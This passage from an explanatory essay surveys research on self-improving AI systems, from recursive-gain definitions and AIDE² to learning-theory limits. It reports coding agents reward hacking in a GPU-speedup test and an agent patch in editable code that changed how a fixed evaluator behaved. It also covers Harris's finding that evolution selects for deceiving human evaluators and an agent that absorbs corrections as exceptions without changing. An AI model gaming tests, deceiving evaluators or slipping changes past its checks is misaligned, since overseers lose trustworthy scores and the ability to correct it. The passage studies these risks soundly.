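None of the differences is significant. In every run, within a few rounds, the agents replaced random choice with a version of a classic method called the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to the score of any option that the search has seldom tried. The bonus was

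$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of children in the whole archive, $n_i$ the number that belong to this agent, and $c$ a weight. With 20 children in the archive, an agent with none gets a bonus of $1.74c$ and an agent with eight gets $0.58c$. Some runs later raised $c$ when progress stalled, and added further bonuses for diverse or recent agents. Zhang and colleagues think that this growing complexity is why the evolved rules did not beat the simple formula. It is also hard to credit the loop with discovering the method, since the language model had presumably read about it many times.

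### When an improvement is recursive

A fixed procedure can keep producing better programs for a long time without getting better at producing them. Luo and colleagues therefore call self-improvement recursive only if it meets two further conditions. First, what the system retains from earlier improvements must make its next revision better. Second, the part that does the revising must use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. The transfer test supports the first condition. The second needs evidence that better meta agents also produce better meta agents, which imp@k doesn't measure because it holds the meta agent fixed and scores only task agents.

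Sunehag turns the requirement into a measurement. A system shows positive recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system itself would need, or a greater one with the same resources. Let $w_r(q,\lambda)$ be the least work in which system $r$ can achieve an improvement of size $q$, given at most $\lambda$ bits of outside information. The first form of recursive gain is then

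$$w_{r_{t+1}}(q,\lambda) < w_{r_t}(q,\lambda)$$

Suppose agent A needs 100 hours of computing to produce agent B, which solves five more tasks than A. If B needs only 80 hours to produce a successor that solves another five, the gain is positive. If B needs 130 hours, the gain is not positive, even though the successor will be the best agent so far. The gain is also positive if B can produce a successor that solves eight more tasks in 100 hours of computing.

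The definition measures each improvement against the system that produced it. If it used a fixed target, such as solving 90 out of 100 tasks, an agent that already solves 89 would look like an excellent improver only because it has so little left to do. The producer must also have contributed, meaning that changing some part of it would change how its successor is produced. An agent whose developers wrote the next version by hand doesn't meet this condition. Sunehag calls a series of such gains recursive improvement, provided that the evaluator and the rules for how work is counted stay the same throughout.

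The number of steps needed to make an improvement of a fixed size cannot keep falling forever. If an improvement takes 100 steps and every generation saves at least one, there can be at most 99 reductions before only one step is left. A longer series requires larger improvements or more outside information.

Recursive gain does not require much intelligence. Sunehag's example is a program that looks up words in an unsorted catalogue. Each search divides the entries into groups and keeps all the groups, so the next search starts from a partly sorted catalogue and takes less work. Undoing one of these divisions makes the next search take as much work as the last, which shows that the saving comes from the groups the program kept. The gains end when the catalogue is sorted.

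### A research agent that works on research agents

In September 2026, five researchers at the company Weco AI reported a more ambitious attempt, a system called AIDE² that has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. In the outer loop, another research agent rewrites the inner agent.

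Srikanth and colleagues keep the two loops' scores apart. While it works on a task, the inner agent sees only public results. It then hands in one solution, and a separate set of private data gives that solution its grade. If agent $a$ hands in solution $\hat{x}_t$ on task $t$, its own grade is the average over $T$ tasks:

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\mathrm{priv}}(\hat{x}_t)$$

A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it gets a higher grade $g$. Every agent has the same budget for each task, so a higher grade has to come from using that budget better. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, hard optimization puzzles from programming contests, and the design of code around language models.

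The main run took eight days and produced 99 rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs also made progress, but the system accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

Some of that rise may be luck in the grading, so the tests on other benchmarks matter more. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks not used in the search. One of these was an unfamiliar problem, changing the core of a physics-based weather model to improve its forecasts. But improvement was uneven, and the fifth accepted agent did better than the seventh on two of the four.

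The search redesigned two parts of the agent:

- The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final one divides its effort among five styles of solution, from conservative changes to complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different style on the best solution so far.
- The starting agent put its entire history into every prompt. The final one uses short summaries, and adds recent error messages only when at least 15% of its solutions have bugs. This made typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter, which leaves more of the budget for further attempts.

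The agent also gained a rule to avoid picking solutions that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule, it never changed a choice. They concede that they cannot say which of the evolved parts matter.

Reward hacking, in which a score improves without the intended benefit, also became less common, although nothing in the search directly rewarded honesty. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code, then checked whether the measured speedup remained when the code ran inside a real training program. The starting agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 test cases (55%), and the final agent did so in 12 (32%). The human-designed agent did so in 15 (39%), which is too close to the final agent's rate to separate them. Private grading may explain part of the fall, because tricks that work only on the public score don't raise the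 private one.

In the main run, the human-designed agent drove the outer loop from beginning to end. It edited each accepted rewrite in turn, and no rewrite ever took over as the editor. Despite its name, then, the run does not test recursion. It is the frozen arrangement, $\mathrm{run}(p_0;\ p, h)$, with a very capable $p_0$.

Srikanth and colleagues do test this, in an experiment they call the ignition test. They put the fifth accepted agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed agent that had produced it. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps, starting with the same program to improve. This is close to the comparison in Sunehag's definition, which compares a successor with its producer on the same job. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The evolved agent got near its final level after about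 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say that doing enough runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive.

An agent thus became much better at research tasks, including some that involve designing agents, but not measurably better at improving research agents. More runs might reveal a difference. Or the outer loop may depend mainly on the language model that does the rewriting, in which case improving the code around the model would help little.

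### Where the ultimate program lies

Opening one part of a system to editing moves the boundary of the ultimate program without removing it. The right-hand column lists what stays fixed and still influences which program comes next:

| System | What it can rewrite | Its ultimate program |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Concepts and heuristics | Includes its user's judgment |
| Self-Taught Optimizer, Gödel Agent | Their own code | The tests and the language model |
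| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks of code, some of its prompts | The evaluator, the loop and the language models |
| ADAS, as rebuilt for *Hyperagents* | Task agents | The meta agent, the choice of parents, the tests and the language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent, including its editing tools | The prompt that proposes improvements, the choice of parents, the tests and the language model |
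| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The choice of parents, the tests and the language model |
| Hyperagents, smaller study | The same, and the choice of parents | The tests and the language model |
| AIDE² | The inner research agent | The outer agent, the rule for accepting rewrites, the tests and both language models |
| Gödel machine | All of its software | The first program, which may no longer exist in memory |

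Keeping the tests fixed protects them from tampering and makes scores from different rounds comparable. Zhang and colleagues accept that some limit on what the system can change will always remain, if only in the hardware, and see their own work as moving that limit outward. They would like the system to be able to change the tests and the outer loop too, once that is safe.

The boundary between the editable and fixed parts can be less firm in practice than in the design. In AIDE², the scoring script for one task had a bug that made every test case fail if any one did. The evolved agent included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch was code in the editable part, and it changed how the supposedly fixed part behaved. An unwelcome change might have got through in the same way.

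The language model is the largest fixed part of each system except EURISKO and the Gödel machine. It writes every proposed edit, so it largely determines which programs the search can find. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts self-improving systems by whether they update this model or the scaffold around it, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. All the recent systems in the table update the scaffold. Training a better model takes far more computation, and for now people direct that work in laboratories.

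### Whole laboratories

A company that uses its models to help build the next ones runs the same loop on a larger scale. The weights change from one generation to the next, and the successor rule consists of researchers, agents, computers and data from outside. Whether such a loop speeds itself up depends partly on what one counts as work. Sunehag counts human and machine work separately, because one can fall while the other rises. If an improvement takes $h$ hours of human work and $m$ hours of machine work, and the laboratory can supply $\theta_h$ and $\theta_m$ hours of each per day, it takes at least

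$$\max\left(\frac{h}{\theta_h},\ \frac{m}{\theta_m}\right)$$

days. Take a laboratory with 40 hours of human work and 500 hours of machine work available per day, in which the two can fully overlap. Agents take over more of the research with each generation:

| Generation | Human hours | Machine hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 4,000 | 8 |

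The second improvement takes half as long as the first but uses twice as much computing, so progress accelerates in calendar time even though each improvement needs more computation. By the third generation, computing is the bottleneck, and saving more human work no longer helps.

Sunehag cites public figures that show much more activity. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, reported 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code ends up in the training data of later models. Scale AI, which supplies training material to laboratories, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved environments where agents practise tasks and are scored automatically. Both trends give the next generation of models more to learn from, and better models can help prepare such material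 faster.

But these figures measure inputs. A commit may be valuable or worthless, and we can't tell from a fivefold rise how much work the next improvement in a model will take. However, a 2020 study of longer-term economic data by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Sunehag also cites, found that research effort had risen across many industries while output per unit of effort had fallen. Progress can still accelerate under those conditions if the available effort grows faster than the effort each advance requires.

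Outside contributions complicate the accounting further. If a laboratory buys practice tasks written by doctors or lawyers, leaving their work out of the total would make the model look like a better improver than it is. A direct test for recursive gain would have an older model and its successor attempt the same improvement, with the same human help, computing and outside data, and compare how far each one got. This would be the ignition test at the scale of a laboratory, and even the small version was too expensive to run to a conclusive result.

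## Where the search ends and what no successor rule can do

When a coding agent stops improving, its developers cannot tell from its scores whether it has found the best program or is stuck. Computability theorists have studied a simpler version of this problem, called inductive inference, since the 1960s. A learner sees the values of an unknown function one at a time and outputs a program after each. The learner is a successor rule, the values are its record, and the search succeeds if the learner ends up with a program for the function.

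### Two kinds of convergence

Suppose the values so far are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A learner might output a program for $2^x$, counting $x$ from 0. If the next value is 31, the learner has to switch, perhaps to a polynomial of degree four that passes through all six values. The seventh value may rule out that polynomial too.

Let $p_n$ be the program that a learner $M$ outputs after seeing $f(0), \dots, f(n-1)$. $M$ identifies $f$ in the limit if it eventually settles on one correct program:

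$$\text{for some } p \text{ and } N:\quad p_n = p \text{ for all } n \ge N, \text{ and } \varphi_p = f$$

Case calls this Ex-learning and thinks of the final program as an explanation of the data. As long as the values keep coming from $f$, $p$ is an end program. The learner may never detect that it has reached $p$, because the definition sets no deadline.

In Bc-learning, the weaker kind of success, the programs may change forever, but from some point on they all compute $f$. Suppose $f(x) = x^2$ except at a few unknown inputs. A learner could output "look up $x$ in the table of values seen so far, and if it isn't there, return $x^2$". The table grows with every value, so the program's text keeps changing, but once the table covers all the exceptions, every later program is correct.

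This learner could settle on one program if it stored only the exceptions. That fix fails in general when the underlying program runs forever on the exceptional inputs, because the learner cannot tell whether the program will run forever or just take a long time. Jānis Bārzdiņš showed that some classes of functions allow only the weaker kind of success. The correct programs may then have to keep getting longer.

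### Gold's theorem

Some large classes are easy to learn, such as the functions computed by programs whose loops have a limit fixed before the loop starts. A learner can list these programs and always output the first one that fits the values so far. This works because every program on the list halts, so the learner can check each one. If a program for $f$ is 500th on the list, the learner changes its program at most 499 times.

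In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no computable learner can identify every total computable function, meaning every function that some program calculates for all inputs. To see why, suppose that a learner $M$ could. We can then construct a function on which it fails:

1. Start with any first value, such as 0. Let $\sigma$ be the list of values so far.
2. Consider two ways to continue $\sigma$, with 0s forever or with 1s forever. Both give computable functions, so $M$ must end up with a correct program for each. Its present program $M(\sigma)$ cannot be correct for both. On at least one of them, $M$ must therefore change its program after finitely many more values.
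3. Try all finite continuations of $\sigma$ until one makes $M$ output a different program. Step 2 guarantees that this search ends.
4. Let $\sigma$ be this longer list, and go back to step 2.

Each round adds at least one value, so together the rounds define a function on every input. The function is computable, because these four steps are a program for it. But $M$ changes its program in every round, so it never settles, which contradicts the assumption.

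More data of the same kind would not help, since $M$ eventually sees every value of $f$. Randomizing the learner does not help much either. Suppose a randomized learner succeeds with probability at least 90% on every function. After $\sigma$, its current program is correct for at most one of the two continuations, so for one of them it is correct with probability at most 50%. On that continuation, the learner must later change its program with probability at least 40%, and some finite part of it is enough to cause a change with probability at least 30%. Repeating this gives a function on which the learner fails to settle with probability at least 30%.

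The theorem is much less restrictive if the learner only has to succeed on most of the functions it is given. If those functions are drawn from a fixed probability distribution over the total computable functions, some finite set of them accounts for at least 99% of the probability. A learner that lists one program for each function in that set succeeds at least 99% of the time, though the hard part is knowing which programs to list.

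### What a learner gains by tolerating errors

Allowing mistakes makes more functions learnable. Even one permitted error in the final program enlarges the set of classes that learners can identify, and each further error enlarges it again. The results that Case reviews answer the question for all total computable functions together:

| What the learner's programs eventually do | Can one learner handle every total computable function? |
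|---|---|
| Stay the same and make no errors | No |
| Stay the same and make finitely many errors | No |
| Keep changing and make no errors | No |
| Keep changing and make finitely many errors each | Yes |

Leo Harrington proved the last result. After seeing $n$ values, one such learner outputs a program that takes an input $x$ and gives each of the first $n$ programs in a fixed list $x$ steps to reproduce the known values. It then runs the first one that succeeds, with $x$ as the input. Once $n$ is large enough, every wrong program ahead of the right one fails this check. The right program passes if $x$ allows it enough steps, so errors remain only for small $x$, but those can include the next input, which the learner most needs to predict. Case cites a proof that every learner of this kind has badly placed errors on infinitely many functions.

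Rolf Wiehagen proved in 1978 that a learner can learn less if it never outputs a program that contradicts the values it has already seen. In Case's example, every program has a number, and each function in the class takes only finitely many values, the largest of which is the number of a program for that function. A learner can identify all of these functions by always outputting the largest value so far. Some of its early programs contradict known data, and Case proves that no learner that avoids such contradictions can identify the whole class. These functions are contrived, but the result shows that rejecting every candidate that fails a known test can limit what a successor rule can learn.

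There is also no best learner. One learner can identify every function whose first value is the number of a program that computes it. Another can identify every function that is 0 from some point on. No single learner can do both, so it is not always possible to merge two successful successor rules into one. Case takes this as a reason for science to have people who think in different ways.

### Rice's theorem

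An evaluator has the different task of determining what a given program does, and no procedure can do this in general. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Take the property of sorting every list correctly, and suppose that some test could always detect it. For any program `q` and input `y`, we could write this program:

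```
r(list):
    run q on y
    return sort(list)
```

If `q` halts on `y`, then `r` sorts every list; otherwise, `r` never returns anything. The test's result for `r` would therefore reveal whether `q` halts on `y`, which no procedure can determine in every case. A similar program works for any other property of this kind. Kleene's fixed points give a shorter proof, since a program with access to its own text could run the test on itself and then behave so that the result is wrong.

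In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) counts the theorem as an obstacle for agents that search through arbitrary programs, because they must evaluate whatever they find. He adds that programs designed for a particular purpose avoid the problem.

They can avoid it because the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove things about particular ones. The two programs for adding up the numbers from 1 to $n$ are an example. The direct sum A and the formula B both give 1 for $n = 1$. Going from $n$ to $n+1$ adds $n+1$ to A's answer, and it adds the same to B's:

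$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

So A and B agree for every $n$, including numbers too large to test. A successor rule can require a proof like this and reject any candidate without one, but it will then reject some good programs. It can instead run each candidate to check something narrower, such as whether it answers 1,000 test questions correctly within a minute.

Running a program for longer can confirm that it halts but can never confirm that it runs forever. Randomness does not help, because if a randomized test were right about every program with probability at least two-thirds, a fixed procedure could simulate its coin tosses and take the majority answer. A test can be right about most programs, but selection can magnify its errors. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a real improvement, and the test accepts every improvement and 1% of the rest. It then accepts about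 ten non-improvements for each improvement.

Even if we know everything two programs do, we may not be able to say which is better. Yampolskiy gives the example of choosing between a program that is better at chess and one that is better at poker.

### How complex a general predictor must be

Legg's theorem, which he includes in *Machine Super Intelligence*, concerns programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. A predictor learns a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for a sequence or a predictor. If a computable predictor $p$ learns every sequence with a complexity of at most $n$, then

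$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

where the constant $c$ does not depend on $p$ or $n$. A predictor that learns all sequences of up to a million bits of complexity must itself have about a million bits.

The proof uses a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what $p$ predicts. If $p$ first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program for the sequence needs only $p$ and a short instruction to flip each prediction, so the sequence's complexity is at most $K(p) + c$. Since $p$ never learns the sequence, that complexity must be greater than $n$.

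Legg also showed that a predictor of about $n + \log n$ bits is enough to learn to predict every infinite sequence printed by a program of up to $n$ bits. Most of the predictor's bits state how many programs of up to $n$ bits print forever. For each new position, the predictor runs all the programs until that many have reached it, then follows the first of those that fits the data. Programs that stop printing eventually drop out, leaving only those that print forever. Such a predictor exists for every $n$, but no procedure can find the required count for every $n$. Any given formal system can prove that predictors have this ability only up to some value of $n$, so an agent that relies on one formal system cannot keep certifying more general predictors.

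In the theorem, a predictor's complexity includes everything it contains when the sequence begins. Wyeth's point about language models applies here, because a short learning program that has already absorbed a lot of data can have very high complexity. The theorem therefore does not limit how general a system can become if it keeps receiving data from outside. It also applies to predictors that guess randomly, because each bit of a sequence can be the one the predictor considers less likely, and the predictor is then right no more than about half the time.

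A predictor can be much simpler if it doesn't have to learn every sequence. The sequence that $p$ fails to learn takes longer to generate than $p$'s predictions do. If we consider only sequences that some program generates within a fixed time per bit, a short but slow predictor can learn them all. It lists all programs, discards those that exceed the limit or disagree with the data, and predicts the next bit with the first one left.

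### Whether self-improving systems end up alike

Yampolskiy predicts that all self-improving systems that aim for superintelligence will converge on the same software, a practical version of Hutter's ideal agent AIXI. He calls this the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Convergence Theory. He also calls it a theorem in a heading, but presents it as an intuition. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes. They will then shrink their code to run faster, until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability.

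He says the systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several of the most intelligent programs are equally short, or if the systems have adapted to different environments.

The inference from speed to size is weak even without these exceptions, because the smallest program is often slow. Levin search is short but very slow, and a long table of stored answers is fast. A system also has no general way to confirm that its program is the smallest, since it would have to show that every shorter program behaves differently. The search in Wang's model can converge on a best program because the model includes one from the start. Real systems that receive different data or make different random choices don't necessarily share a target. A system that only needs to succeed most of the time can also stop long before it finds the smallest program.

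A narrower kind of convergence is easier to believe. Yampolskiy imagines a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. It might run 20% faster after the first pass and a further 3% faster after the second, and soon it would find nothing more to improve.

He also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of how it solved it, so the program could solve the problem all along. This is the interpreter argument again, and it is valid for a closed system with unlimited time. The conclusion fails if there is a deadline, because a program that takes a year to solve a problem may turn itself into one that solves each similar problem in a minute. It also fails if the program learns something from outside before it rewrites itself.

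### When a useful edit weakens learning

An agent that edits itself can also change the set of models it chooses from when it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which an edit raises the agent's utility on the evidence it has but removes the conditions that let it learn reliably. The key condition is that the set of models has limited capacity. One common measure of capacity is the largest number of examples the set can fit under every possible labeling.

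Suppose an agent marks an email as spam if it has more than a certain number of links. The best threshold classifies 17 of 20 labelled emails correctly. The agent then edits itself so that it can store exceptions, adds the three emails it got wrong, and raises its score from 85% to 100%. But if it can store any number of exceptions, it could have fitted any labels, so its perfect score is no evidence that it will be right about the next email.

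In the 2025 model, an agent edits itself only after proving that the edit raises its utility immediately. The spam filter's edit meets this requirement. The Gödel machine's target theorem is stricter. It covers all of the machine's later utility, so any loss from poorer learning would count against the edit.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same idea to safety. Guarantees that hold for every distribution of data remain valid only if all the models the agent could reach through its edits stay below one fixed limit on capacity. Human feedback is also data, so an agent without such a limit could store each correction as an exception and otherwise behave as before.

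These results concern worst-case guarantees and do not mean that a high-capacity agent will fail. Many neural networks that could memorize all their training data still do well on new examples. Randomness does not restore the guarantee, which already allows a small probability of failure. If an agent's capacity grows slowly enough relative to the number of examples it has seen, its errors can still shrink as it sees more data, but no one can specify in advance a number of examples that will always be enough.

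### Evolution among self-designing AIs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies a whole population of programs that design their own successors. His space of programs is infinite and forms a tree, so a lineage never returns to an earlier program. $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$ produces program $n$, given that it produces a successor at all. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing power that people allot to $m$'s descendants, so people control the fitness but not the designs. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

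$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting with one unit of each gives:

| Generation | A's lineage | B's lineage | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99% |

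Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. Like clade metaproductivity in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it measures a program by what its descendants achieve.

Fitness can fall to zero in this model if every program in a lineage designs a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that fitness rises under two assumptions. First, the fitness of all programs reachable from the starting one has a finite upper limit $f^*$. Second, every program has a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. The average fitness then converges to $f^*$, and nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close to $f^*$.

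The proof compares the growth rates of unlocked and locked programs. The unlocked population grows by a factor of at most $(1-\eta)f^*$ per generation, because a fraction $\eta$ of its offspring are locked. Locked copies of a program with nearly the highest fitness grow by a factor of almost $f^*$. If $\eta$ is 10%, the ratio of unlocked programs to these locked copies shrinks by about 10% per generation, and after 100 generations it is about 38,000 times smaller.

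A locked copy is an end program, and in the long run locked copies make up almost the whole population. The theorem therefore describes a search that keeps what it has found and uses less and less of its computing power to look for anything new. The result fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program can then be fit enough to outweigh every earlier locked copy, even though most of its offspring may be useless, and this can happen repeatedly.

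A program can have high fitness and still be bad for people. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. A program that gets 6 units of fitness from ability and 3 from deception would beat an honest one that gets 8 from ability. He suggests that people allocate computing power by objective tests instead of their own judgment. Coding agents can game tests too, so this would help only if the tests are hard to game.

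The model includes randomness through $Q$, but it tracks average amounts in an unlimited population. In a laboratory with a few dozen programs, the best lineage could die out by chance before it produced a locked copy. Programs in the model also cannot change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to people, so the theorem does not cover systems that keep learning from outside. The theorem's conclusion is about shares of the population, which is enough if the system only needs to succeed most of the time, but not if one bad program can do unlimited harm.

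### A new claim about open-ended intelligence

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) claim that no system with a fixed starting state and fixed rules can be open-ended. They describe an intelligent agent as a series of formal systems $F_0, F_1, F_2, \dots$, each with its own language and axioms. Each system after $F_0$ settles a question its predecessor could not. Let $H_n$ be the history up to $F_n$, and let $K(H_n)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $H_n$.

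Their central assumption is that every new system adds at least $c$ bits of information that no program could work out from the history, plus a small allowance for bookkeeping. This gives

$$K(H_n) \ge K(H_0) + c\,n$$

Now suppose that a fixed rule $\Theta$ generates the history from a fixed starting state $\sigma_0$. A program can then print $H_n$ if it knows the rule, the starting state and the number $n$, so

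$$K(H_n) \le K(\Theta, \sigma_0) + 2\log_2 n + O(1)$$

The first bound grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only with the logarithm of $n$, so the first eventually exceeds the second, which is a contradiction. Suppose $c$ is 1 bit and the rule and starting state together take 1,000 bits. Ignoring the constants, the history needs at least 1,100 bits by step 1,100, but it can be described in about 1,020.

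This step is correct. The bookkeeping allowance uses $n$ for the length of an object in one formula and the number of a step in another, but Hegelich and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption that avoids this problem, that $K(H_n)$ grows in proportion to $n$ on average. Mahoney had already proved essentially the same upper bound, for the same reason. In that proof, which Yampolskiy cites, the $n$th program in a series of self-improvements has a complexity of at most about $\log n$.

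The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, which requires steps that nothing could compute from the past, whereas a closed deterministic system computes every step that way. This matters for intelligence only if intelligence needs that kind of novelty. A closed program that lists proofs in arithmetic would find new theorems forever, although its first $n$ theorems have a complexity of only about $\log n$. Hegelich and colleagues reply that listing everything is not intelligent because it involves no selection. But the program could keep only the theorems that shorten later proofs, and the same bound would apply.

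They also apply the theorem too widely. They argue that it covers every individual agent because every physical system is finite, but a finite system can still receive information. An agent that records a coin toss at each step gains about one bit per step and almost certainly satisfies the weaker assumption, though it need not be intelligent. The theorem therefore does not limit systems that receive data or use real randomness. Requiring an agent to succeed usually rather than always makes no difference, because the bound applies to any history a closed deterministic system produces.

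Hegelich and colleagues list four things that could change to escape the limit: the system's language, its rules, its description of itself and the information it gets from outside. In a closed deterministic system, changing the first three does not help. If the original program computes those changes, that program and the number $n$ still determine the whole history. Their proposal for groups of agents adds an unlimited external memory, so the group never has to repeat an earlier state. But a blank memory contains no information, so the bound on complexity still applies. New information has to come from what the agents observe.

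Their most concrete proposal is a way to continue when a proof search gets stuck. A Gödel machine ignores any rewrite it cannot prove useful. Their agent would instead take one of the unproved statements on which the stuck proof depends and create two successors, one that adopts the statement as an axiom and one that adopts its negation. Both successors are consistent if the statement is undecidable in the old system, but one is inconsistent if the old system could have settled it with more work. No general procedure can determine in advance which case the agent faces.

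Consistency is also too weak a standard for accepting a successor. Suppose Peano arithmetic cannot settle whether a certain program ever halts. The program must then run forever, because if it halted, a record of its steps would prove that it does. Adding the false axiom "this program halts" still gives a consistent system, and an agent that accepted that system could wait forever for the program's answer.
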